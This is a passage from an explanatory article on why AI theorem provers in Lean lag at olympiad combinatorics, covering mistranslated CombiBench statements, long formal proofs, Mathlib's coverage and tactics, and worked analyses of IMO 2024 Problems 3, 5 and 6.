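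3. If the monster is in the last column, he does the mirror image of this.

### The same game in Lean

Myers wrote the Lean version that is now in Mathlib's archive. Compfiles' *Imo2024P5*, an entry in a catalogue of contest problems in Lean, reproduces his statement. Eleven definitions come before the theorem, of which these are the most important:

| Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `MonsterData` | An assignment of a column to every row between the first and the last, with no column used twice |
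| `Path` | A finite list of squares from the first row to the last, each next to the one before |
| `firstMonster` | The first monster on a path, or `none` if there isn't one |
| `Strategy` | A rule that takes the results of the attempts so far and returns the next path |
| `play` | The results of a strategy's first k attempts against a given placement of monsters |
| `ForcesWinIn` | The property that a strategy succeeds within k attempts for every placement of monsters |

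The theorem then fits on one line, whose main part is `IsLeast {k | ∃ s : Strategy 2022, s.ForcesWinIn k} answer`. It means that the answer is the smallest k for which some strategy always succeeds within k attempts. Here 2022 is the number of monsters, which also fixes the size of the board.

Several of these definitions require the translator to make a choice. In the original problem, Turbo can decide each step as he goes. In Myers's version, he commits to a complete path before each attempt. The two versions are equivalent because Turbo learns nothing along the way except that he hasn't met a monster yet, but the translator has to notice that. Committing to a finite path also stops Turbo from wandering forever, which a step-by-step version would have to rule out separately.

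The translation isn't entirely literal. In Myers's version, a path may touch the last row, turn back and then run into a monster. Lean counts this as a failed attempt, although under the original rules Turbo would already have won. The answer stays the same because Turbo can always choose the path that stops on reaching the last row.

A small slip in `ForcesWinIn` would have changed the problem. The definition requires one strategy that works for every placement of the monsters. If the translator reversed the order of the quantifiers, each placement could have its own strategy, and the answer would drop from 3 to 1. The 2022 monsters are in different columns, so one of the 2023 columns is empty, and a strategy chosen for that placement can send Turbo straight down it. Lean would accept either version as a well-formed statement.

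The proof also requires extra work. More than thirty general lemmas about squares, paths and strategies come before the argument that two attempts aren't enough. One shows that a path from the first row to the last visits every row in between. Others formalize the phrase "mirror image". The archive defines the reflection of a square, a path and a placement of monsters, and proves that reflecting everything also reflects the first monster on the path. The staircase is given by a formula in which, with rows, columns and squares numbered from 0, square i is in row ⌊(i + 1)/2⌋ and column ⌊i/2⌋ + 1, except for the final step.

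A strategy in Lean must also return a path for every list of earlier results, including impossible ones. Myers therefore defined Turbo's third attempt even for monsters that the second attempt could never have met. This let him write the strategy first and prove afterwards where the monsters could be.

### Faulty statements

When Liu and colleagues announced CombiBench on the Lean forum in April 2025, readers soon found mistakes, although at least two reviewers had checked every statement. Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, looked at four problems and judged three of them wrong. Myers found more. The table shows how different the mistakes were:

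| Problem | Mistake in the Lean statement | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Given 997 points, show that the midpoints of all pairs include at least 1,991 different points | The points may coincide | The theorem is false, since 997 copies of one point have one midpoint |
| Split a club into two groups in which everybody has met everybody else | Members must also have met themselves, which the definition of a graph forbids | The assumptions contradict each other, so anything follows |
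| Find how many squares of a board guarantee a right triangle, however one picks them | It asks for the smallest set of squares that contains a right triangle | The answer is trivially 3 |
| Determine when a board has an odd number of domino coverings | It counts a covering again for each way to label the dominoes and their halves | The count is always even |

In one of Myers's examples, a rule looks correct in Lean but has no effect. In Problem 4 of the 2018 IMO, Amy and Ben take turns placing stones on a 20 × 20 grid of points, and no two of Amy's stones may be exactly √5 apart. The task is to find how many stones she can be sure of placing, and the answer is 100. But the formal version uses Mathlib's default distance for pairs of real numbers, which is the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances. Between grid points this is always a whole number, so the rule forbids nothing and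 Amy can always place 200 stones, enough to fill half the grid. Myers found the same wrong distance in two other IMO problems in CombiBench.

Kim Morrison, a mathematician and Lean developer, pointed out that readers were finding about one error per problem examined, so outsiders should expect nearly all the unexamined statements to be wrong too. Myers came to agree after checking more statements. The sample wasn't random, because he had begun with problems whose geometrical wording makes them awkward to translate. Liu and colleagues corrected Rute's examples within a day and promised to check every problem over the next two weeks.

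These mistakes make CombiBench's early scores a less reliable measure of provers' ability. No prover can prove a false statement, however good it is at combinatorics, while contradictory assumptions let a prover score without solving the intended problem. Myers thought that the errors probably invalidated the leaderboard. The low scores from the spring of 2025 therefore partly reflect the translators' difficulties. Faulty statements also occur outside combinatorics, as in miniF2F, but a game with a board, moves and strategies gives translators more opportunities for error than an inequality does.

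CombiBench's longest statement had a different kind of flaw. It describes a game in which Alice and Bob take turns building bridges between islands, two of which have a factory, and whoever connects the factories loses. The version Liu and colleagues first published uses a function marked `partial`. Lean normally requires a guarantee that a recursive function will always stop. Marking the function `partial` waives this requirement but also hides its definition from proofs, so a prover can't unfold it to reason about what it does, even though a computer can still run it. If the winner depends on such a function, the theorem may be impossible to prove or disprove.

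Nobody in the forum discussion mentioned the island game, and it is unclear whether the promised check led to a correction. In October 2025, Liu and colleagues' project page still presented the game as the benchmark's longest statement.

### From two paragraphs to 2,054 lines

Even when the formal statement is perfect, the proof must still be written, and a short argument can become very long in Lean. On Problem A5 of the 2025 Putnam exam, for example, AxiomProver turned a two-paragraph idea into 2,054 lines.

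Let f(s) be the number of orderings of the numbers from 1 to n that follow a given pattern s = (s₁, …, sₙ₋₁) of rises and falls. The problem asks which patterns make f(s) largest, and cutting each ordering at its largest or smallest number leads to the formula

$$2f(s)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\binom{n-1}{k-1}\,f(s_1,\dots,s_{k-2})\,f(s_{k+1},\dots,s_{n-1})\,\varepsilon(s,k).$$

The 2 on the left is there because every ordering can be cut in two places, at its largest number and at its smallest. On the right, k is the position of the cut, the binomial coefficient counts the ways to divide the other numbers between the two sides, and the two values of f count the ways to arrange each side. The last factor, ε(s, k), is 1 if the largest or smallest number can be in position k, and 0 if neither can. It is always 1 at the ends of the ordering. Anywhere else, it is 1 only if the pattern changes direction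 at position k, forming a peak or a valley.

With three numbers, the three possible cuts of the pattern "rise, fall" contribute 1, 2 and 1. The total is 4, so f is 2, and the two orderings are 1 3 2 and 2 3 1. For the pattern "rise, rise", the middle cut contributes nothing, so the total is 2 and f is 1. In general, if a pattern alternates between rises and falls, every cut contributes a term, and the shorter patterns on either side of the cut alternate too. Induction on n then shows that the alternating patterns, and no others, allow the most orderings.

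A formal proof has to supply steps that readers take without noticing. For example, if the numbers to the left of the cut are 3, 7 and 8, they have to be renamed 1, 2 and 3 before they form an ordering of the numbers from 1 to 3. A Lean proof has to define this renaming, prove that it preserves rises and falls, and prove that every choice of numbers with two shorter orderings gives exactly one full ordering. It also has to handle the cases in which one side is empty. Axiom's staff attribute the length of the file to such corner cases and bookkeeping, but say that nobody had tried to shorten it.

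A5 fits the experience of people who formalize olympiad problems. In the discussion of CombiBench, Myers wrote that a formal solution to a combinatorics problem can reach a thousand lines even when the problem isn't very hard. His own first attempt took 3,000 lines, which he attributed partly to inexperience. When Zgonnik (2025), in *combinatorics in mathlib*, asked why Lean was still bad at combinatorics, Myers replied that the gap between an ordinary solution and a formal one does seem larger there than in algebra or number theory.

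Long proofs could particularly hurt a search like AlphaProof's. AlphaProof discounts a branch's score for each remaining step, so a proof five hundred steps away and one six hundred steps away both score less than 0.01. The scores then barely distinguish a branch that is making progress from one that isn't. The effect is weaker when a proof splits into separate goals, because AlphaProof scores the split by its hardest goal, not by their combined length. The formula suggests that long chains of bookkeeping are a handicap, but it doesn't show how much of the gap they explain.

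Proofs in other subjects also grow when formalized. In AxiomProver's solution to B2, a calculus problem from the same exam, a simple lemma that a quantity is positive takes more than 60 lines. In A4, a problem about matrices, most of the proof checks that a circle of 2,025 vectors has the required properties, which Axiom's staff say a human mathematician would accept as intuitive. A6, a number theory problem, took five hours. This view can explain the gap only if combinatorial proofs grow more than others, and the main evidence for that is still the judgement of experts such as Myers.

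### Fewer problems to learn from

Formalization might also hold provers back indirectly. Provers such as AlphaProof train largely on problems that a language model has translated into Lean. If these translations fail more often in combinatorics, the prover has fewer usable combinatorics problems to train on, and it will do badly even on problems that an expert has translated correctly.

Pu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MathForm*, tested how well models translate statements. Each model had eight attempts at every problem. The table shows the share of problems for which at least one attempt both compiled and, in the opinion of a judge model, had the same meaning as the original:

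| Translator | FormalMATH-Lite (mostly contest problems) | CombiBench (combinatorics) | FATE-X (advanced algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-32B | 94.6% | 49% | 13% |
| ReForm-32B | 95.5% | 55% | 25% |
| MathForm-8B | 95.1% | 47% | 37% |

This view predicts the drop from the first column to the second. MathForm-8B produced Lean code that compiled for 93% of the CombiBench problems, so its main difficulty there was getting the meaning right. By contrast, only 54% of its translations of the advanced algebra problems compiled. The judge agreed with human experts on 89% of a test set of 200 translations.

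The low FATE-X scores in the last column suggest that combinatorics is not uniquely hard to translate. FATE-X covers subjects such as homological algebra, where the translator has to work with Mathlib's more elaborate definitions. Olympiad algebra needs none of these definitions, so the low FATE-X scores don't undermine the comparison between olympiad subjects.

An earlier test, reported in *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), found an even larger gap. The paper's best model translated 40.5% of FormalMATH-Lite correctly at the first attempt but only 6.9% of CombiBench, even though it was given any extra definitions that the CombiBench statements needed. The paper attributes the difficulty to the complex real-world situations in combinatorics problems. Models can misread even a simple situation. In one problem, doughnuts are sold only by the dozen, at $7.49 a dozen, and a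 customer wants at least 550. An older translation model set the price at $7.49 per doughnut, which raises the bill from $344.54 to $4,134.48.

The 6.9% is probably too low. Wu and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if one automatic tactic could prove it equivalent to the human-written Lean statement. Longer statements can be written correctly in more ways that such a tactic won't recognize. A correct translation would also fail whenever CombiBench's own statement was wrong. Their model was also trained on data that resembles FormalMATH-Lite but not CombiBench. Claude 4, a general-purpose model without that training, had a smaller gap, scoring 20.8% on FormalMATH-Lite and 9.7% on CombiBench.

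*DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) describes its model as trained mainly on number theory and algebra. Pu and colleagues observe that existing translation datasets concentrate on contest problems in the same two subjects.

The effect of bad translations on a prover is harder to establish. AlphaProof can still learn from a mistranslated problem, but what it learns may have little to do with combinatorics. The faulty problem about 997 points would train it to put all the points in the same place, and the one about the club would train it to look for contradictory assumptions. AlphaProof could train on many nominally combinatorial statements and still get little practice with colourings, strategies or invariants.

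Better data does improve translation. Pu and colleagues trained copies of the same base model on 100,000 examples from each of three datasets, and their scores on CombiBench ranged from 25% to 36%. But these scores measure translation, not proving. Testing the indirect route properly would require training two copies of a prover on datasets that differ only in how many faithful combinatorics statements they contain.

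### Hand-written statements and human proofs

Chang objected that people translated the 2024 problems by hand, so AlphaProof can't have failed because of a bad machine translation. Experts also wrote and checked the statements in Lean-IMO-Bench, yet LEAP solved only two of the eight hard combinatorics problems. These cases rule out the simplest version of the view, in which provers fail because they never receive a correct statement. They don't address Buzzard's point that a correct statement can still be inconvenient, or the argument about training data.

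Geometry was harder to state formally than combinatorics. Shortly before the 2024 IMO, Myers wrote Lean statements for problems on that year's shortlist, as he explains in *IMO 2024 shortlist statments* (2025), but he left out geometry because Mathlib lacked too many of the necessary definitions. He cautions that he had not carefully checked the statements.

People, including Myers, have also formalized complete solutions to both of the problems that AlphaProof missed. In the discussion that Zgonnik began, Myers noted that these problems were C4 and C7 on the shortlist, which orders the problems in each subject roughly by difficulty. Morrison added that the weakness of AI systems at olympiad combinatorics in Lean doesn't show that combinatorics is hard to do in Lean. But in the discussion that Wieser opened, one of the people who had annotated AlphaProof's proofs said that combinatorics problems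 and their solutions are very hard for humans to formalize.

The human proofs show that Lean can express these arguments, but the people who wrote them had an advantage over AlphaProof. Myers worked from the official solution to Problem 5, so he knew about the staircase before he wrote any Lean. AlphaProof searched entirely in Lean, so it had to find the idea and formalize it at the same time. Its failure doesn't show which of the two was too hard. AxiomProver's solution to A5 is more informative about the difficulty of formalization alone, because people found the idea natural. The bookkeeping made the proof very long, but the system still finished it.

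## The view that the library and its automation are the obstacle

Much of the bookkeeping in a long Lean proof would be unnecessary if Mathlib already contained the results. Liu and colleagues argue that combinatorics is at a disadvantage because Mathlib lacks definitions and theorems for combinatorial topics, so a prover has to build everything from scratch. When they published CombiBench, they planned to add its new definitions to Mathlib and to develop a separate library of combinatorics theorems.

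Lean gives a prover a library of theorems, which a proof can cite, and automatic tactics, which can also prove statements that are not in the library. Lean could have too little of either for combinatorics.

### How much combinatorics Mathlib contains

Xiong, Lv and colleagues (2025) write that Mathlib had more than 180,000 theorems but "only over one hundred" in combinatorics. Their paper, *A Combinatorial Identities Benchmark for Theorem Proving via Automated Theorem Generation*, presents LeanComb, a collection of combinatorial identities. Three of the researchers also worked on CombiBench.

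That count is almost certainly far too low. Nine files from Mathlib's combinatorics folder, on topics such as graphs, matroids and families of sets, contain 194 declarations, mostly theorems and definitions. The folder has at least 52 files, so if the others are of similar size, it holds more than a thousand declarations.

Comparing combinatorics fairly with other subjects is harder. *The Network Structure of Mathlib* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2026) groups the library's 7,563 files, as of February 2026, by how they import one another, and lists the main folders in each large group. Those lists include 52 files from combinatorics and 1,119 from algebra. Both numbers are minimums, because each list omits folders with only a few files in that group. Number theory has its own folder but appears in none of the lists.

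It is also unclear how much of Mathlib's recent growth was in combinatorics. The Lean community's *Mathlib statistics* gives totals of 220,675 theorems and 107,386 definitions, roughly 10,000 more theorems than in May 2025, but doesn't break them down by subject.

Even exact totals would be a poor guide to how much Mathlib helps with olympiad problems. Much of its algebra and number theory covers university-level topics, such as number fields and L-series, that olympiad solutions don't need. Some of the basic tools for counting, such as finite sets, permutations and binomial coefficients, are outside the Combinatorics folder.

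A theorem in the library can also be closely related to a problem but not solve it. Mathlib has a theory of derangements, which are orderings that leave nothing in its original place. The same idea solves CombiBench's problem about orderings that leave no *even* number in its original place, but a prover can't answer it by citing a theorem about derangements.

Some gaps in Mathlib are deliberate. *Sequencelib* (2026) says its developers wanted to add results from a textbook exercise to Mathlib. The results were about Sylvester's sequence (2, 3, 7, 43, …), in which each term is one more than the product of all earlier terms. After a discussion with some of Mathlib's main maintainers, the developers started a separate library for sequences instead. A lemma written for one olympiad problem would presumably face similar difficulty. Combinatorial games also have a library outside Mathlib, according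 to *TheoremGraph* (2026), which maps the links between theorems in 25 Lean libraries. A prover that loads only Mathlib can't use anything from these libraries.

### What automatic tactics do for algebra and number theory

The tactic `ring` proves identities such as (x + y)(x² − xy + y²) = x³ + y³. It multiplies out both sides, puts the terms in a standard order and compares them. Nobody has to store this identity in Mathlib, because `ring` can prove it whenever a proof needs it.

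Inequalities need more than expansion. The following complete proof shows that ab + bc + ca is never larger than a² + b² + c²:

```
example (a b c : ℝ) :
    a*b + b*c + c*a ≤ a^2 + b^2 + c^2 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b), sq_nonneg (b - c), sq_nonneg (c - a)]
```

The brackets contain three hints, each stating that a certain square is at least 0. The tactic `nlinarith` assumes that the inequality is false and looks for a combination of the available facts that leads to a contradiction. Here the three squares add up to

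$$2(a^2+b^2+c^2)-2(ab+bc+ca).$$

If the inequality were false, this sum would be negative, but a sum of squares can't be. When the hints aren't enough, `nlinarith` also multiplies pairs of facts and tries the products. Whoever writes the proof may still have to find good hints, but can then express the idea behind the proof in a single line. AlphaProof's proof of the 2020 IMO inequality ended this way.

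For whole numbers, `omega` handles statements built from addition, comparison, and multiplication or division by fixed numbers:

```
example (n : ℕ) (h : n % 6 = 3) : 3 ∣ n ∧ n % 2 = 1 := by
  omega
```

This proves that if n leaves remainder 3 on division by 6, then n is odd and divisible by 3. The tactic writes n as 6q + 3 and shows that no whole number q makes the conclusion false. It can't handle products of two unknowns or powers such as 2ⁿ, but the library often can. For example, Mathlib contains Fermat's little theorem, which gives the remainders of certain powers on division by a prime.

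Mathlib contributors rely on different tactics in different subjects. Li and colleagues counted 325,454 tactic uses in 79,910 proofs. The most common tactic, `rw`, replaces an expression with an equal one and made up 17% of all uses and 20% of those in algebra. Proofs in measure theory more often cite a fact with `exact` or set up an intermediate claim with `have`. Li and colleagues give no figures for combinatorics. The tactics people choose in a library of general theory also may not be the best ones for olympiad problems.

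### Consider the leftmost cell

Many olympiad solutions in combinatorics contain a sentence such as "consider the leftmost such cell". Lean can express this, and a theorem in Mathlib even guarantees that the cell exists:

```
example (S : Finset (ℕ × ℕ)) (h : S.Nonempty) :
    ∃ c ∈ S, ∀ d ∈ S, c.2 ≤ d.2 :=
  S.exists_min_image (fun c => c.2) h
```

S is a finite set of cells, each given by its row and column. If S isn't empty, it contains a cell c whose column number is no larger than that of any other cell d in S.

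But this line is only the easy part. Before using it, a prover has to decide which cells belong in S and prove that S isn't empty. Afterwards, it has to work out why the leftmost cell is useful, usually by arguing that some other cell would have to be even further left, which is impossible. It may also have to deal with two cells that share the leftmost column.

Bob's strategy in Problem A3 of the 2025 Putnam exam, which is to switch the first nonzero digit between 1 and 2, depends on a choice of this kind. To justify it in Lean, a prover has to do the following:

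1. Show that there is a nonzero digit, so that a first one exists.
2. Define the string that results from the switch.
3. Show that the switch leaves the first nonzero digit in the same position. Switching twice therefore restores the original string, which is why the strings form pairs.
4. Show that both strings in every pair are used or both are unused after each of Bob's moves, so his next reply is always legal.

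Mathlib helps with the first step, and `omega` can settle comparisons between positions in the third. General tactics such as `simp`, which simplifies expressions with stored rules, can handle many small steps. But no tactic proposes a pairing of positions from a description of a game, or proves that a proposed pairing wins. Even with the right idea, a prover must write the argument out, whereas `nlinarith` completes many inequalities once given the right hints.

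### Checking every case

Lean has very strong automation for one type of combinatorics problem, the type with few enough cases to check one by one. On CombiBench, Gemini used `native_decide` to count the three-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to 20 that contain no two neighbours. The tactic turns the claim into a computer program and runs it, so anyone who accepts the proof has to trust Lean's compiler as well as its kernel. A stricter tactic, `decide`, has the kernel do the calculation, but it is usually much slower.

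The `native_decide` tactic accounts for much of the early success on CombiBench. Kimina-Prover solved three problems that no other model in the original test solved, and Liu and colleagues printed the proofs. Each proof rewrites its problem as a search through a finite set and then calls `native_decide`.

| Problem | Cases to check | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count the strings of 13 zeros and ones with exactly six zeros | 8,192 | 1,716 |
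| Count the ways to fill eight places from four symbols so that three particular symbols appear exactly once each | 65,536 | 336 |
| Count the orderings of the numbers from 1 to 8 that leave no even number in its original place | 40,320 | 24,024 |

Two of the three printed Gemini proofs also depend on this tactic. The exception is the short argument about 2 × 2 magic squares.

Enumeration stops working when the problem asks about every n. If the numbers run from 1 to n instead of from 1 to 20, the number of three-element subsets without neighbours is

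$$\binom{n-2}{3}.$$

A computer can confirm this for n = 20, n = 21 and so on, but it can't check every n, so a proof needs an idea that works for all n at once. One such idea is to write the subset as a < b < c, then subtract 1 from b and 2 from c. For example, the subset {2, 5, 9} becomes {2, 4, 7}. Since b and c were each at least 2 larger than the number before, the three new numbers are still different, and the largest is at most n − 2. Adding the 1 and the 2 back recovers the original subset. So there are exactly as many subsets without neighbours as there are three-element subsets of the numbers from 1 to n − 2.

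Mathlib already has a theorem that counts the subsets of a given size, so the last step is to cite it. But a prover first has to find the subtraction, define it in Lean, and prove that it matches each subset of one kind with exactly one of the other.

A problem with fixed numbers can also have too many cases. In the problem about Turbo the snail, the size of the board is fixed, but the number of ways to place the monsters is 2023!, which has more than 5,800 digits.

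### LeanComb and combinatorial identities

Some combinatorics problems are much closer to algebra. The LeanComb collection consists of 727 theorems about combinatorial identities, which are equations between expressions such as sums of binomial coefficients. Of these, 418 identities and 209 supporting lemmas are for training, and the other 100 identities are for testing. Xiong and colleagues illustrate the collection with

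$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}n\binom{n-1}{k-1}=n\sum_{l=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{l}.$$

Their Lean proof has three tactics. One `rw` moves the factor n inside the sum on the right, another renumbers the terms of the sum on the left, and `simp` finishes the proof. Proofs in the training set average 8.9 steps, and the longest has 98. The whole collection required only nine new definitions, for objects such as Stirling numbers, which count the ways to divide a set into groups.

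These problems suit Lean because algebra can often replace the combinatorial argument. Vandermonde's identity, which is in the collection, gives an example:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{r}\binom{n}{k}\binom{m}{r-k}=\binom{n+m}{r}.$$

One can prove Vandermonde's identity, Σₖ C(n, k) C(m, r − k) = C(n + m, r), by counting the committees of r people that can be formed from n women and m men. The right side counts them all at once, and the left side counts them by the number of women, k. One can also prove it algebraically, by comparing the coefficients of xʳ on both sides of (1 + x)ⁿ(1 + x)ᵐ = (1 + x)ⁿ⁺ᵐ. Problems about games or tilings seldom have such an algebraic alternative.

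Xiong and colleagues also used the regular form of these proofs to generate more training data. Their program follows a known proof partway, tries different tactics from that point, and turns the equation that remains into a new theorem. After two rounds it had produced 260,466 theorems, all with Lean proofs. This works because a partly rewritten identity is usually still an identity. It is harder to get new colouring problems from unfinished arguments about colourings.

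The test used four small language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had already trained on Mathlib. Each model had one attempt of up to ten minutes at each of the 100 test identities. The table shows the range of scores across the four models:

| Additional training | Identities proved |
|---|---|
| None | 9–10% |
| LeanComb's training set | 15–19% |
| LeanComb's training set and the generated theorems | 22–26% |

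The gains show that more practice on similar problems helps, but not that a larger library would, because the extra theorems served as training examples. Even the best model failed on about three quarters of the identities, so short human proofs and suitable tactics didn't make the subject easy for these models, which are small and old by the standards of late 2026.

The collection also covers little of the combinatorics found in olympiads. Of the 418 training identities, 68 are in categories from calculus, such as integration. Liu and colleagues note that proofs of such identities often use techniques from analysis instead of purely combinatorial reasoning.

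### Would more theorems help?

Yaël Dillies, a co-author of CombiBench, gave a more qualified account of Mathlib's weakness in July 2025, in the forum discussion that Zgonnik began. Dillies agreed that Lean doesn't have much combinatorics, but added that simple combinatorics is relatively easy to build on top of what it has, and that much depends on the area. This doesn't quite contradict CombiBench's case, because an experienced user may find it easy to write a missing definition and a few lemmas about it, while a prover trained on few examples of this may not.

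In the same discussion, Kim Morrison objected that AI systems can be bad at combinatorics in Lean without combinatorics being hard to do in Lean, which leaves room for that possibility. Zgonnik replied that if people can write these proofs, AI should be able to as well. Morrison answered that this was still far from true. The gap between AI and people has narrowed since then. Five months later, AxiomProver proved both A3 and A5 on the Putnam exam.

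Kevin Buzzard raised a more basic difficulty in the earlier discussion that Chang started. He said Mathlib may already contain theorems, such as results about powers modulo n, that help with a number theory problem, but it could be of no use for a problem about hidden dangers on a board, where the prover may have to come up with every idea itself.

This helps to explain why combinatorics lags. A prover working on a number theory problem can cite part of the argument, while one working on a board problem has to produce all of it. But it also counts against the proposed remedy, because adding thousands of combinatorics theorems to Mathlib won't make a board problem's solution easier to find if that solution wouldn't cite any of them. Chang had similarly doubted whether the number of combinatorics theorems in Mathlib matters much for olympiad problems, which might not use many deep results.

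Results on CombiBench give this doubt some support. *VERITAS* tested 55 problems, 29 from Brualdi's textbook and the rest from olympiads and similar contests. A language model sampled five times per problem, without the paper's search method, solved ten problems, all from the textbook. If missing theory were the main obstacle, one might expect textbook exercises to be solved least often, because they draw on subjects such as graph theory and combinatorial designs. But they are also easier than the contest problems, so this is only weak evidence.

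The claim that provers fail at olympiad combinatorics because Mathlib has too few combinatorics theorems is therefore weak. A better version is that Lean lacks reusable tools for elementary steps that recur in these solutions, such as following a path across a board or matching two sets one to one. Joseph Myers suggested in Zgonnik's discussion that general lemmas and tactics might be missing, and that an AI system could search large numbers of Lean proofs for patterns worth turning into new ones. People formalizing other board problems could reuse some of the general lemmas from his proof for Turbo the snail if those lemmas were in the main library.

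*DreamProver* (2026) presents a prover that builds up a lemma library of its own. One of its lemmas states that n can be written as an ordered sum of k positive whole numbers in

$$\binom{n-1}{k-1}$$

ways. The prover uses it to show that there are 126 ways to write 10 as a sum of six such numbers. Unlike a check of all the cases, the lemma also works for other values of n and k.

Tools like these would shorten proofs and leave a prover more time for the mathematics, but they would not supply the main idea, such as Turbo's staircase, for an unfamiliar problem.

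## The view that provers lack informal human insight

Another explanation for the gap is that olympiad combinatorics depends on inventive ideas that people find by drawing pictures and trying small cases, and that a search through Lean steps rarely reaches. In the Turbo the snail problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, for example, somebody had to think of the staircase-shaped path before anyone could formalize a solution.

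### Two hard problems from 2024

David Wärn gave the clearest version of this view in March 2025, in the discussion that Chang started, although he called it a non-expert opinion. He compared Problems 3 and 6 from the 2024 IMO, which were both in slots for the hardest problems. AlphaProof proved Problem 6 but not Problem 3.

Problem 6 is about functions f that turn rational numbers into rational numbers. For every x and y, at least one of these equations must hold:

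$$f(x+f(y))=f(x)+y\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(f(x)+y)=x+f(y).$$

The task is to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for any one such function. The answer is 2.

Wärn wrote that people find this problem difficult because the proofs are long and unintuitive, but that the search space is highly constrained. Every intermediate step has the form "for all x and y, if A = B then C = D", where A, B, C and D combine x, y and f with plus and minus signs. The first steps of a solution look like this:

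1. Put y = x. Both equations turn into f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x), so this holds for every x.
2. Suppose that f(a) = f(b), and put x = a and y = b. By step 1, the first equation becomes a + f(a) = f(a) + b, and the second becomes b + f(b) = a + f(b). Either way a = b, so f never takes the same value twice.
3. Put x = 0 in step 1. This gives f(f(0)) = f(0), and by step 2 it follows that f(0) = 0.

Many harder steps follow. But a prover can come across steps like these by substituting simple expressions, and Lean confirms each one immediately.

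Problem 6 does require some invention. To show that the answer is 2 and not 1, a solver has to find a function for which f(r) + f(−r) takes two different values. One example is f(x) = 2⌊x⌋ − x, where the sum is 0 if r is a whole number and −2 otherwise. Google DeepMind quoted Timothy Gowers, who helped grade the solutions, as saying it was impressive that AlphaProof could find a non-obvious construction. Still, the function is a short expression made of symbols that Mathlib already has, whereas Wärn argued that Problem 3 requires the solver to invent a whole new kind of object.

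### A list that counts itself

Problem 3 starts with any finite list of positive whole numbers. Each new entry is the number of times the entry before it has appeared so far. Solvers must prove that the entries in odd positions or those in even positions eventually repeat in a cycle.

Newman (2024), in *What It's Like To Solve a Math Olympiad Problem*, described how he solved an olympiad problem, including his false starts. He had competed for the United States in 1983 and 1984, and estimated that he took at least two or three times as long as contestants are allowed.

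He began with a single 1, which leads to

1, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 5, 1, …

Every other entry is 1. Newman suspected that 1 would always end up as the most common number, which would explain the pattern, but he couldn't prove it. He then tried starting with 1, 2, 2:

1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 4, 1, 3, 2, 5, 1, 4, …

This time every other entry alternates between 1 and 2, and the 2s keep up with the 1s, so his guess was wrong.

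A list that starts with 3, 3 takes longer to settle. There are two 3s, so the third entry is 2. That is the first 2, so the fourth entry is 1. The first ten entries are

3, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4

and the next sixteen are

1, 3, 5, 1, 4, 2, 4, 3, 6, 1, 5, 2, 5, 3, 7, 1.

From the 14th entry on, the even positions run 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. (Newman miscounted the 4s in this example and got the cycle 2, 1, 3. The slip did no harm, because he only wanted a feel for how such lists behave.)

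Newman had no plan for a full proof, so he tried to prove whatever he could. He found that the numbers that appear infinitely often are exactly those from 1 up to some k (3 in the last example), and that every sufficiently large number appears at most k times. Small and large entries must therefore eventually alternate, because by then a small number has appeared so often that its count is large, while a large number has appeared so rarely that its count is small.

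By this point Newman was getting a headache, because each entry is a count that is then itself counted. Glen (2024), in *Visualising combi, ft. IMO 2024/3*, avoided this difficulty with a picture. Glen helped to grade that year's IMO and solved the problem in under an hour without paper, finishing it on a bus.

In Glen's picture, every entry is a dot on a grid. Its column is the number, and its row is how many times that number has now appeared. If a dot lands in row 5, the next dot goes in column 5. The two roles that confused Newman are now the two directions of the grid. The dots all stay within an L shape, and eventually they jump back and forth between its upright part, where the small numbers are, and its foot, where the large ones are.

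### Inventing a state

A standard way to prove that a process repeats is to show that it has finitely many possible states and that each state determines the next. Some state must then come up twice, and everything after it repeats too. Newman's example is to start with 3, keep adding 3, and write down only the last digit, which gives 3, 6, 9, 2, 5, 8, 1, 4, 7, 0 and then 3 again.

Problem 3 doesn't come with such a state, because each new entry depends on the whole list so far, and the list keeps growing. The solver has to make up a state that contains enough information to determine what happens next but little enough that only finitely many states are possible. Newman went through several candidates:

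| Candidate for the state | Does it determine the next state? | Are there finitely many? |
|---|---|---|
| The whole list so far | Yes | No |
| The latest small number, and how often each small number has appeared | Yes | No |
| The ranking of the small numbers by how often they have appeared | No | Yes |
| The latest small number, and the differences between those counts | Yes | Yes, but this needs a proof |

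The ranking isn't enough because it doesn't show the size of the gaps. If 1 has appeared one time fewer than 2, the next appearance of 1 brings them level, but if 1 has appeared ten times fewer, it stays behind.

The differences work because of a simple rule that holds once the list has settled down. Suppose that the small number 3 has just appeared for the sixth time. The next entry is then 6, and the one after that counts the 6s. But a 6 appears exactly when some small number makes its sixth appearance. So the next small number is the number of small numbers that have appeared at least six times. The table follows the list that starts with 3, 3:

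| Latest small number | Appearances of 1, 2 and 3 | Small numbers that have appeared at least as often | Next small number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (18th entry) | 4, 4, 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (20th entry) | 5, 4, 6 | 1 and 3 | 2 |
| 2 (22nd entry) | 5, 5, 6 | 1, 2 and 3 | 3 |
| 3 (24th entry) | 5, 5, 7 | 3 | 1 |

Every count in the last row is one higher than in the first, so the differences between the counts are the same. The latest small number is also the same, so the state has repeated and the cycle 1, 2, 3 goes on forever.

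For a full proof, one also has to show that the differences can't grow without limit. With k = 3, the argument has two parts:

1. Apart from any head start in the opening entries, 3 can't get ahead of 2. A 3 appears only after some large number's third appearance, and that number's second appearance has already produced a 2. For the same reason, 2 can't get ahead of 1.
2. The smaller numbers can't run away from the larger ones either. Suppose that 1 and 2 had pulled far ahead of 3. After a 1 or a 2, the next small number would be at most 2, because only 1 and 2 have appeared that often. So 3 would never appear again, although it is one of the numbers that keep coming back.

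The same argument works for any k because there are finitely many states, so one must repeat, and the small numbers repeat with it.

Other inventions also work. Glen reduced the grid to coloured blobs on a number line and found a quantity that can drop only finitely many times before the process settles. Newman had looked for a quantity of this kind and given up. This makes the difficulty Wärn describes a little less forbidding, because a prover has a huge space to search but more than one object in it would work.

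### Invention inside a single proof

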